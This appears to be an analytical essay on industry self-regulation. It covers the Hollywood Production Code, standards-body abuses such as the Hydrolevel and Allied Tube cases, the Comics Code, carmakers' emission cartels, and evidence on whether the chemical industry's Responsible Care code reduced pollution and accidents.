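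Exclusion from theatres was a much stronger sanction. Five companies (Paramount, Fox, Warner Bros., RKO and Loew's, which owned MGM) controlled about 2,800 of them. These were only 16 per cent of the theatres in operation but included more than 80 per cent of the first-run theatres in the main cities, where new films opened. First-run theatres as a group took well over half of the industry's domestic revenue. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that a first-class independent film without a seal would fail financially at once, because none of the 2,800 could show it.

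The PCA was thus much stricter than economic models of self-policing predict for an organisation that worked for its members, probably in part because it could not hide a lax decision. Anyone could buy a ticket and judge what Breen had passed. State censors and the Legion judged every important film, and both could punish the studios if they disliked the result. They played the government's role in Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment.

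### What the studios gained

The most direct gain was fewer cuts by censors. Maltby reports that the Code had reduced these cuts by 30 to 50 per cent by about the end of 1931, even though state censors were becoming stricter. Much of this benefit came from telling studios in advance what censors would remove, and did not depend on the seal or on Breen, since the reduction came before the PCA existed. The advance warnings also helped with foreign markets. For example, Hollywood's married couples slept in single beds because the British censors required it.

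A seal did not guarantee that a film would escape censorship, however. In 1941 the PCA passed *Two-Faced Woman*, an MGM comedy in which Greta Garbo pretends to be her own twin and seduces her husband. The Legion condemned it, Boston and Providence banned it, and censors in Chicago, Milwaukee and Omaha ordered cuts. MGM withdrew the film and called back its stars to shoot a new scene, but it still failed.

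The second gain was political. Koppes identifies three federal threats to the studios in the 1930s: a national censor, a ban on block booking and an antitrust case. Congress never created a national censor, and bills to ban compulsory block booking passed the Senate twice but died in the House of Representatives both times. In 1936, as part of its campaign against those bills, the association gave legislators bound volumes of PCA decisions as evidence that the industry was regulating itself. It is therefore hard to doubt that the members used the Code to forestall regulation.

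The studios would not give up block booking, which guaranteed a market for their weaker films. Bertrand and colleagues report that religious and civic groups opposed the practice because it interfered with a town's choice of films. Maltby argues that in 1929–30 and again in 1933–34 the association turned a quarrel over trade practices into one over film content, where concessions would cost the studios less.

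For a similar reason, the studios also turned down reformers' occasional suggestions to restrict certain films to adults, as British theatres did. This would have protected children while leaving adults free to see what they liked. But the studios had borrowed heavily to build their theatres and wanted every film to sell to the largest possible audience, so they made one set of rules for everyone.

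The Code's role in holding off antitrust law is less clear. Samuelson (2014), in *The Patriotic Play*, attributes the long delay in the government's case mainly to the industry's close relations with President Roosevelt. The public did not necessarily lose when Congress left censorship to the studios, since a federal censor might have been just as strict and much harder to remove. The American Civil Liberties Union's anti-censorship campaigners also protested against the PCA, but they had few allies. By the association's own count, 128 newspapers approved of the Legion's campaign and only 20 opposed it.

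The Code also made it harder for new producers to compete. Conant (1982) argues in *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered* that the major companies used it to reinforce an illegal cartel, because no new producer could take on a controversial subject and still expect national distribution. An unknown company can't easily outspend MGM on stars and sets, so a subject that MGM avoids may be its best chance of attracting attention. Bertrand and colleagues add that the PCA could, without refusing a seal, ask for small cuts that removed whatever made the film worth seeing.

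But they also noted that independent producers had made few complaints about the PCA. Breen may have treated them fairly, or they may have kept quiet because they needed the major companies' theatres. Breen made the big studios change their films as well, and their control of theatres would have kept many newcomers out even without the Code. The evidence that members designed the Code to raise rivals' costs is therefore weak. It better supports Bertrand and colleagues' more general worry about whether any group of companies should have the power to approve its competitors' products.

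The last benefit was that the PCA helped studios avoid offending anyone powerful enough to cause trouble. It called this "industry policy" and applied it alongside the Code, though it had little to do with morals. When Columbia planned *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about reporters, Breen warned that it might insult newspapermen, and the producer agreed to remove the drunken reporters. Breen also defended rejecting material that made a villain of a United States senator, showed dishonest police officials or reflected badly on lawyers, doctors or bankers as a class. For the film *Winterset* he suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic". In 1936 MGM abandoned an adaptation of Sinclair Lewis's political novel *It Can't Happen Here* after paying $200,000 for the rights. Maltby describes this as a business decision to protect foreign sales, but critics at the time accused Hays's association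 of political censorship.

Breen's letters did not clearly distinguish breaches of the Code from guesses about what censors would do or matters of industry policy, so producers could not easily tell which objections they were free to ignore. As a result, a system the studios had justified as a way to protect children also protected bankers and senators from criticism.

### Sincere reformers and real costs

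Some of the people behind the Code cared little about the studios' profits. Lord believed that films with noble characters could become "the greatest natural force for the improvement of mankind". He worried about people in small towns, who he thought had less experience of the world and were easier to lead astray. Breen plainly wanted to change the films, not only to improve their publicity. He despised the producers and wrote privately that they cared for nothing but money. His motives were not entirely admirable, since his letters to fellow Catholics were virulently anti-Semitic and blamed Jews for immoral films.

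Those differences cost member firms money. In 1933 the association held up several nearly finished films for extensive revision, including *Baby Face* and *The Story of Temple Drake*. RKO had to change the plot of *Ann Vickers* so drastically that, in Maltby's judgement, the film contradicted itself. After July 1934 studios heavily reworked a Mae West film and a Jean Harlow film and dropped planned projects, and Breen refused to let them re-release many older pictures. Unlike the list of 1927, the Code of 1934 therefore made studios do expensive things that they had been unwilling to do by themselves.

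The studios may have earned some of this back. Box-office receipts recovered from late 1934, led by neighbourhood theatres and by family films such as Shirley Temple's. RKO already had a hit with *Little Women* in 1933, and the studio's head of distribution took this as proof that the public was eager for clean, wholesome films. But the economy was recovering at the same time as receipts, so it is impossible to say how much the Code contributed.

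Historians disagree about how far outside pressure was responsible for the Code. The older account, which Hays himself encouraged, is that public outrage forced a reluctant industry to reform. Koppes stresses that the industry benefited, because the Production Code Administration stopped studios from undercutting one another and brought the order that a cartel needs. Maltby treats the Code as part of a longer negotiation between the studios and the groups that claimed authority over public morals, in which economic interests mattered more than the content of films.

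The timing suggests that both pressure and profit mattered. From 1930 to 1932 the studios had the same written rules as in 1934 and largely the same interest in avoiding censorship, yet many evaded the Code. They submitted in 1934 only after the bishops threatened their theatres, which an account based on profit alone leaves out. But pressure alone doesn't explain why the settlement covered bedroom scenes and left block booking intact. Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists fits this outcome well. The Catholic campaigners supplied the moral argument and monitored the results, while the industry kept its most valuable practices out of the settlement.

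### What ended the Code

*How Antitrust Ruined the Movies*, a 1996 opinion piece in Mises Daily, argues that antitrust law destroyed the Code. It claims that the government accused the studios of using the Code to discriminate against independent producers, that only this charge succeeded, and that the resulting break-up of the studios removed their reason to keep standards high.

When the Justice Department sued eight film companies on 20 July 1938, in what became the *Paramount* case, it alleged, according to Maltby, that they used the Code to censor the entire industry and to keep out films on controversial subjects. The lawsuit soon led the association to narrow its use of the Code, ten years before the Supreme Court ruled. Francis Harmon, an assistant to Hays, had already warned that the PCA must separate its binding decisions under the Code from its advice, and he proposed that it stop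 judging whether a political film was desirable. PCA officials became much more careful about objecting to films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, and in March 1939 Hays publicly praised films about social conditions.

The Code's moral rules survived. Early in 1941 the PCA refused to pass the film-maker Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* because of several dozen shots that it thought drew too much attention to Jane Russell's figure. It granted a seal that May as part of a compromise, on condition that Hughes follow the association's separate code for advertising. He didn't, and in 1946 the association moved to revoke the seal. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n* (Judge Bright, 1946), his company asked for an order to stop the association from revoking the seal and from conspiring with its members to keep the film out of theatres. Hughes needed the seal because his distribution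 contract with United Artists required one (Motion Picture Herald, 1946).

Bright refused to grant the order in June 1946, so his ruling was not what weakened the Code. It was only preliminary, and Showmen's Trade Review (1946) quoted Hughes's promise to fight on at the full trial. A few weeks later, Variety's *Johnston Office Laying-off 'Outlaw' Situation Because of Hughes' Crisis* (1946) reported that the association had been expected to revoke the seal and expel Hughes, but had postponed the matter after he crashed his plane in Beverly Hills.

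Bright was also one of three judges who decided the *Paramount* case that same month. Time's *Divorce Denied* reported that the judges found the companies had violated antitrust law through fixed ticket prices, block booking and other practices, but let them keep their theatres. The government appealed, and the charges in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948) concern the distribution and exhibition of films. The Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* lists what the case changed: the five companies that owned theatres had to separate them from their distribution business, and the courts banned block booking and minimum ticket prices, among other practices. None of the listed changes concerns what films could show. The companies lost over prices and theatres, so the opinion piece is wrong about which charge succeeded.

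The Code's seal had been powerful because the companies behind the Code also controlled the best theatres. Between 1948 and 1952, each of the five companies agreed to a court decree that separated its studio from its theatres. A first-run theatre in Chicago or Philadelphia then depended on its own profits and had no parent studio that had promised to honour the seal. Conant reports that the number of independent producers increased greatly. In 1953, a year after the last decree, the producer Otto Preminger released a mildly risqué comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal. He made enough money to show that a film no longer needed one.

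By then the studios also had less to fear from government censors. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects films, overturning the central holding of *Mutual*. New York's censors had banned *The Miracle*, an Italian film, as blasphemous, and Joseph Burstyn, an independent who wanted to show it, challenged the ban. The major studios had not brought such a case in the 37 years since *Mutual*. Koppes suggests that they had come to find censorship useful, as long as they ran it themselves. The ruling did not apply to the Code, since the First Amendment restrains governments and not private associations, and it did not declare all censorship unconstitutional. But it weakened the threat that had made the Code's restrictions worthwhile for members.

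Television changed the market at the same time. Attendance at indoor theatres fell 70 per cent, from 3.35 billion in 1948 to 1.01 billion in 1958, according to Conant's figures. Families could now watch harmless entertainment at home for free, so studios had less reason to make every film suitable for everyone. Foreign films, many of them franker than Hollywood's, rose from 19 per cent of the features the major companies showed in 1946 to 43 per cent in 1956.

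These changes came so close together that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. The *Paramount* decision probably did most to weaken the seal's power over outsiders, since a film like Preminger's needed theatres that were free to book it. But the decision doesn't explain why the studios wanted looser rules. Had they kept their theatres, they would still have faced television and foreign competition, and they could have rewritten the Code together whenever they chose. They relaxed it considerably in 1956, and it lasted until 1968, twenty years after the decision. The association then replaced it with age ratings, which were much like the limits on audiences that the studios had refused to adopt in the 1930s.

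## How have members turned codes against rivals or against stricter safety?

Breen's rulings on films were matters of taste, so it was hard to prove that he had treated anyone unfairly. Engineering codes can be abused too, even though engineers can test whether a valve shuts or a pipe burns. Someone still has to write each rule and decide what it means, and the people who know enough to do so often work for companies that sell the product. Some have used that position to keep a competitor's product off the market. Members can also apply a code more leniently to themselves than to outsiders, or agree that none of them will offer more safety than the law requires.

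Much of the detailed evidence comes from court cases, and hardly anyone sues over a committee that works well. The cases therefore show how manipulation happens, but not how common it is among the many standards that exist. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in one of these cases in the 1980s, put the total at 32,000 standards, issued by more than 420 private organisations.

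### A boiler code and a competitor's device

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that publishes more than 400 codes. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had made its boiler code law by 1982. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point of a gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades.

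The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began to win customers. McDonnell & Miller sold a float that fell with the water level, while Hydrolevel sold a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges, so its surface can dip below a probe briefly even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep the boiler from switching off needlessly.

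In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it so that the answer would be no.

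Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter, and ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed it to Hardin, who had helped to write it. Hardin replied that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. Because he called his reply "unofficial", he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. But ASME still sent it out on its own stationery, signed by an employee who had not checked it.

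That conclusion was wrong as a general rule, because a probe that sits high enough stops the fuel in time even with the delay. But McDonnell & Miller had its salesmen say that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but in the same letter it stood by its earlier reply and added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had behaved properly. James's part in drafting the question came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

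Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything for salvage value except the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and the insurance company that employed Hardin settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court ordered it to pay more than $7 million. An appeals court found that amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the misconduct or its officials had meant to benefit it. Justice Harry Blackmun answered that requiring approval would reward an association for not monitoring its officials. In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to ruin. He feared that ASME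 would stop answering questions. Instead, it began to publish its answers, and corrected a few after reviewing them for publication.

An internal McDonnell & Miller memorandum from November 1973 makes it hard to believe that the interpretation was made in good faith. It recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The writer called this a planned strategy and cited the company's market share of over 70 per cent as proof that it worked. A careful engineer might have objected to a delay on a safety device without any thought of sales, because a delay sounds dangerous. The Court noted that nobody had asked it to judge an interpretation made in good faith.

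### Steel producers at a fire-safety meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had stronger safeguards than ASME, but a group of steel companies evaded them. The association revises the National Electrical Code, which covers building wiring, every three years. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), a lawyer for one of the companies said that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with changes. Many inspectors, insurers and contractors also refused products outside the code.

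The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1978 a company called Carlon asked the association to allow plastic conduit too, claiming that its product bent more easily, cost less to install and was less likely to cause short circuits. According to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the proposal went first to a panel of experts on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. The panel rejected it, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. A simple majority of the members who attended the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980 could still overrule the panel.

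Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests to plan for that vote, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and attend. Allied alone brought 155, among them sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The recruits' fees and travel cost more than $100,000. Allied gave its voters a seating chart and boxed lunches, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. Few had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke in it. The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members present favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

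Carlon had not tried to match them. Its organiser believed until about 18 April that the rules did not allow such a motion from the floor. By the time he learned otherwise, it was too late to sign up voters, who had to have been members for 30 days. Carlon appealed to the association's board of directors, which ruled that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them.

Allied argued that it had acted for safety, and both sides accepted that there was a scientific basis for worrying that burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. It also found that Allied had subverted the association's process, that it could have voiced its opposition in ways less harmful to competition, and that Carlon had lost $3.8 million in profits. Antitrust law triples such damages,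 to $11.4 million in this case.

The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and in all buildings in 1987. Allied's lawyer took the 1984 limit as proof that neutral people still had doubts, and he was probably right. But Allied could have put a serious argument about fumes to the experts instead of bringing voters who said nothing.

Allied also argued that packing the meeting was a kind of lobbying, because states copied the code into law. Antitrust law lets competitors lobby a government together, even to harm a rival. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument 7–2 in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Justice William Brennan wrote that companies could still lobby legislatures and argue the scientific evidence before a private committee, but could not fill the deciding body with people who shared their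 financial interest. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that people who helped write safety codes would now risk antitrust suits whenever their efforts reduced competition.

### A seal that a manufacturer could not do without

A safety seal harms an outside firm most when suppliers refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it. Radiant Burners made gas burners for heating and twice submitted one to the American Gas Association, whose seal of approval utilities and city governments relied on. The association refused both times. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that competing manufacturers and two gas utilities were, or had been, represented on the committee that decided. It also alleged that the two utilities would not supply gas for its burners, which would have left buyers unable to use them.

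The American Gas Association (1960) replied that its standard required a metal part where Radiant used ceramic, and that Radiant had never claimed to meet the standard or shown that a competitor had received a seal without meeting it. The association added that compliance was voluntary and that it was entitled to control its own seal.

Two lower courts dismissed the case before any trial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), holding that the complaint described a possible violation of the Sherman Act. Nobody had yet tested the facts, so the case can't show that the association behaved badly, and the metal requirement may have had a sound reason. But the allegations, if true, show how much harm a seal could do. ASME's letter and the vote in Boston made customers reluctant to buy, whereas a utility that cuts off the gas leaves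 them no choice. In 1988 the Supreme Court noted that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter antitrust scrutiny than an agreement on the standard alone.

### Why the committees were easy to capture

States, insurers and customers treated these private decisions as final because they lacked the time or knowledge to repeat the work. One engineer's letter or a four-vote majority could therefore decide whether a product sold. Influencing a decision also cost little compared with what a firm stood to gain. The steel companies spent about $100,000 on a vote that, by the jury's estimate, cost Carlon about $3.8 million.

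A ban on interested experts would leave few people able to write the rules. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a discussion of the Hydrolevel case by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), says interested engineers can ethically take part if the committee balances the different interests and everyone discloses their own. Both conditions matter, but neither would have been enough. ASME presumably knew where its subcommittee's vice chairman worked. It did not know that he and Hardin had helped write the question, and it had no rule that sent the answer to someone with no stake in it. NFPA carefully balanced its expert panel but let a meeting that anyone could pack make the final decision. By 2024 it had changed this, and at that year's technical meeting it told members that their votes were only recommendations to its standards council (NFPA, 2024).

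### Film ratings for studios and for independents

A rule can be fair as written and still favour members when it is applied. The age ratings that replaced the Production Code in 1968 are a good test of this, because the major studios' trade association runs the system with the theatre owners and rates independent films as well as its members' own. The difference between two ratings can be worth a lot of money, because a teenager can buy a ticket to a PG-13 film alone but needs an adult for one rated R.

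Waguespack and Sorenson (2011), in *The Ratings Game*, asked whether established studios got milder ratings than independents for the same content. Because independents may make franker films, the researchers compared films that reviewers outside the industry had scored similarly for sex, violence and profanity. Films from the association's member studios tended to receive less restrictive ratings than comparable independent films. So did films whose producers and directors were better connected within the industry.

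Unlike a lawsuit, the study covers ordinary decisions, most of which nobody complained about, so it can detect a pattern too slight for any one film-maker to prove. But it can't identify the cause, and an impartial board could produce some of the same gap. Raters are supposed to consider whether a killing is comic or cruel, which a violence score does not capture. Major studios also know from long experience what raters object to, and they can afford to recut and resubmit a film. Trimming a scene by a few seconds may earn a milder rating while hardly changing an outside reviewer's score.

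The system did little to rule out favouritism, however. The association kept most raters' names secret, and a film-maker who appealed faced a board drawn largely from studios and theatre companies. Until 2007 the rules also prevented film-makers from citing other films in an appeal. An independent film-maker therefore could not argue that a major studio had received a more lenient rating for a similar scene, which is the most obvious way to show unequal treatment.

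### Did comic-book publishers use their code to remove a rival?

The Comics Code of 1954 is often cited as a code aimed at one competitor. William Gaines's EC Comics published *Tales from the Crypt*, *The Vault of Horror* and other successful horror and crime comics. In October 1954 a new association of publishers adopted a code that banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and vampires, ghouls and the walking dead from stories. The association's president, John Goldwater, published *Archie*, a wholesome comic about teenagers. Wholesalers would no longer carry most comics without the association's seal, and within about two years EC had stopped publishing comic books.

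The suspicion is reasonable because the rules fit EC's titles so closely, and the way the association applied them adds to it. Gaines stayed out at first, then joined when wholesalers returned his new, milder comics. By EC's own account, the association's reviewer later objected to a science-fiction story against racial prejudice because its hero, an astronaut, was black. Nothing in the code prohibited that. Gaines printed the story anyway and soon gave up comic books for *Mad*, which he had already turned into a magazine that the code didn't cover.

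But public anger had put EC in serious trouble before the code existed. Campaigners had been attacking crime and horror comics since the late 1940s, and some towns had held public burnings. In the spring of 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile delinquency. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings that April, where Gaines said a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. In September, a month before the association adopted its rules, he announced that he would drop his horror and crime titles.

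Two other facts count against a plot. The ban also hurt members: Harvey and Atlas, the forerunner of Marvel, had published a good deal of horror and had to stop. And Dell, the largest comics publisher, refused to join the association but kept selling comics without the seal because parents and shopkeepers trusted its Disney titles. If wholesalers had wanted only to help the association punish outsiders, they would have dropped Dell too.

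The publishers probably wrote the code to save their industry from censorship and did not mind that EC would suffer most. That would explain the result without a plan against Gaines. Publishers lacked the protection of an independent appeal. The reviewer worked for an association of Gaines's competitors, and a publisher who thought a decision had no basis in the rules could appeal only to those competitors.

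### Agreeing not to offer cleaner cars

In the cases above, someone lost business and had a reason to complain. When all the main producers agree to keep safety low, as in the lift brake example, none of them has that reason to complain.

Los Angeles had a severe smog problem by the early 1950s, and scientists traced much of it to cars. American carmakers responded with a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share any patents on pollution controls royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It alleged that since 1953 they had used the programme to delay pollution controls and had agreed to install them only on dates they all accepted.

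Sharing patents for free reduces what an inventor can gain. Suppose one carmaker spends 50 million on a device that cuts exhaust fumes. If it keeps the patent, it can sell the device to competitors or advertise a cleaner car. If it must give the patent away, its competitors get the device for nothing and it has lost 50 million. A working device might even cost all the carmakers money, because a government can then require it, and buyers pay little extra for air that everyone breathes. Each company therefore does best by spending little, as long as it can trust the others to do the same.

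The best evidence for the government's account came from California. The carmakers had told the state in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. State law required controls once officials had approved at least two workable devices. That year they approved four, all from independent manufacturers that had no part in the agreement and a strong incentive to prove that controls were possible. The carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models with their own systems.

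The companies denied the charge and defended the programme as a way to avoid duplicated research and put the best device in every car. That is a respectable reason to cooperate, but no court decided whether it was the real one. The case ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they had to end the patent agreement, stop coordinating when they installed devices, and license their existing patents free to anyone who asked. Several cities and states opposed the settlement, partly because a trial might have produced findings they could use in their own claims for damages.

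The European Commission reached a firmer conclusion about a later group of carmakers in its *Car Emissions* decision of 8 July 2021. Modern diesel cars can spray a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had discussed this choice at regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and shared an understanding of how much fluid an average car would use. Each company therefore knew that its competitors would not try to win customers with a cleaner car.

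Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission found that they broke competition law by agreeing not to compete on doing so. It did not find that the agreement made any car break the legal limits. This was its first cartel decision based entirely on limits to technical development, rather than on fixing prices or dividing markets. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this type of case was new.

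All three companies acknowledged their part to settle the case, but they did not accept that it had done any harm. BMW said the talks had not influenced its product decisions, and Volkswagen said no customers had suffered. Some of the discussion was useful. Drivers benefit if every car takes the same nozzle, and the Commission told the companies it had no objection to a standard filler neck, common quality requirements for the fluid or joint work on dosing software. The engineers could have agreed on all of this and still left each company to choose its own tank size.

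## Have codes made industries safer where the effect was measured?

The best accident and pollution figures for judging an ordinary code come from the American chemical industry, which adopted the Responsible Care code after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The American nuclear power industry founded a much stricter safety institute after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear plants then improved a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

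### What chemical companies promised

Canada's chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The association made the code a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms, which produced most of the industry's output.

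Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, grouped into six codes on matters such as emergency planning, pollution and worker safety. The practices covered what a company should organise, but set no level of safety or cleanliness for it to reach. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

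Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but at the time of the study it had never done so. It relied instead on meetings where leading companies could embarrass the laggards, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An early Australian study, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme and recommended regulating the industry differently.

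### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 larger American factories have had to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They included only the 246 chemicals that stayed on the reporting list throughout and weighted each by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For one of their two measures they also compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry, because making synthetic fibres, for example, pollutes more than producing industrial gases.

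Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up mainly among firms outside the code. After 1989, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 9-point gap is roughly 2 to 17 points.

Members were larger, better known and dirtier for their type of plant than outsiders, so King and Lenox adjusted for these differences. The 9-point gap remained when they also compared each firm only with itself over time. On their other measure, a firm's rate of improvement relative to similar plants, members again did worse, but in the same within-firm comparison the difference could have been due to chance. That measure covered only the years after 1989, so the comparison relied on only the few firms that joined or left in those years. King and Lenox concluded that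 the code had not made its members improve faster, but were cautious about claiming that it had slowed their improvement.

They also considered ways the comparison might be unfair to the code. Members may have reported their releases more fully than outsiders did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Or the code may have led campaigners to focus on the firms outside it, which then cleaned up. The comparison would then count the outsiders' improvement against the code, even though the code had helped cause it.

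In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with self-selection more directly. They looked for factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local politics in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the promised work. When Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that New Jersey's politics do not affect. If the code works, pollution should fall in Louisiana too. This method is impossible for firms with a single plant, so the economists used other predictors of joining, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

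In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. Correcting for self-selection shrank the difference to between 3 and 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from 2 per cent less pollution to 12 per cent more. Most of the apparent harm had come from dirtier firms choosing to join. But in the study published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, the two economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of progress.

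The estimate changed so much between the two versions of the study that it must depend on the sample and the modelling. The predictors are also open to doubt. Firms that joined the association decades ago may own older plants, which would affect pollution directly. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Responsible Care raised members' pollution by 15.9 per cent, but neither version found that it reduced pollution, and neither did King and Lenox.

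The code seems to have helped its members in another way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the firms set up their self-regulatory programme. The programme thus protected the members' shared reputation, as they had wanted, even though they did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

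### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists got a more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

The economists' presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counts 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies had to report to the federal workplace safety agency. In the raw figures, members did worse than non-members, with 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The favourable result therefore depends entirely on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without the code.

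To make that estimate, they used federal rules that required plants to install the best available controls for certain hazardous air pollutants. A firm that released mostly those pollutants had to clean up anyway, so it could meet the code's pollution commitments at little extra cost and get the publicity of joining. The economists argued that the mix of pollutants should not otherwise affect accidents, since a filter on a chimney does not stop a worker falling or a tank exploding. They also adjusted for the plant's size, its past inspections and fines, and how polluting it was.

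Their model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the rate outsiders actually had. Members did run larger and dirtier plants, but a gap that large is hard to accept without more evidence. The result is also statistically weak, since it is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

The estimated reduction of 85.9 per cent in the type of accident the code was meant to prevent can't be taken literally. These accidents were leaks, fires, explosions and others involving related safety violations, and they made up 212 of the 304. The model implies that members would have had 6.70 of them a year per 100 plants without the code, which is impossible if they would have had only 4.31 accidents of all kinds.

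A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar outsiders, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or a little under 30 per cent of members' actual accident rate. Even this smaller reduction would avoid losses that the economists value at $180 million a year. Both methods found a reduction, so the code probably did prevent some accidents, but the smaller estimate is easier to believe.

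### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who pays for accidents and who pays for pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. Preventing one can be fairly cheap if senior managers pay attention, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the data were not regulated, so a company that released less of them might earn nothing by it. On this account, the code prompted managers to do things that were already in their companies' interest.

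If that is right, the code should have had the most effect on the accidents that cost companies most. The larger estimated reduction in leaks, fires and explosions fits this, but it comes from the impossible figures above. The economists found no clear effect on fatal accidents, though there were only about 100, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The two sets of results may also differ partly because a company can misjudge its emissions without anyone noticing but can hardly overlook a death. Nobody seems to have tested the first explanation directly, for example by checking whether members cut releases of expensive chemicals, which waste more money, faster than releases of cheap ones.

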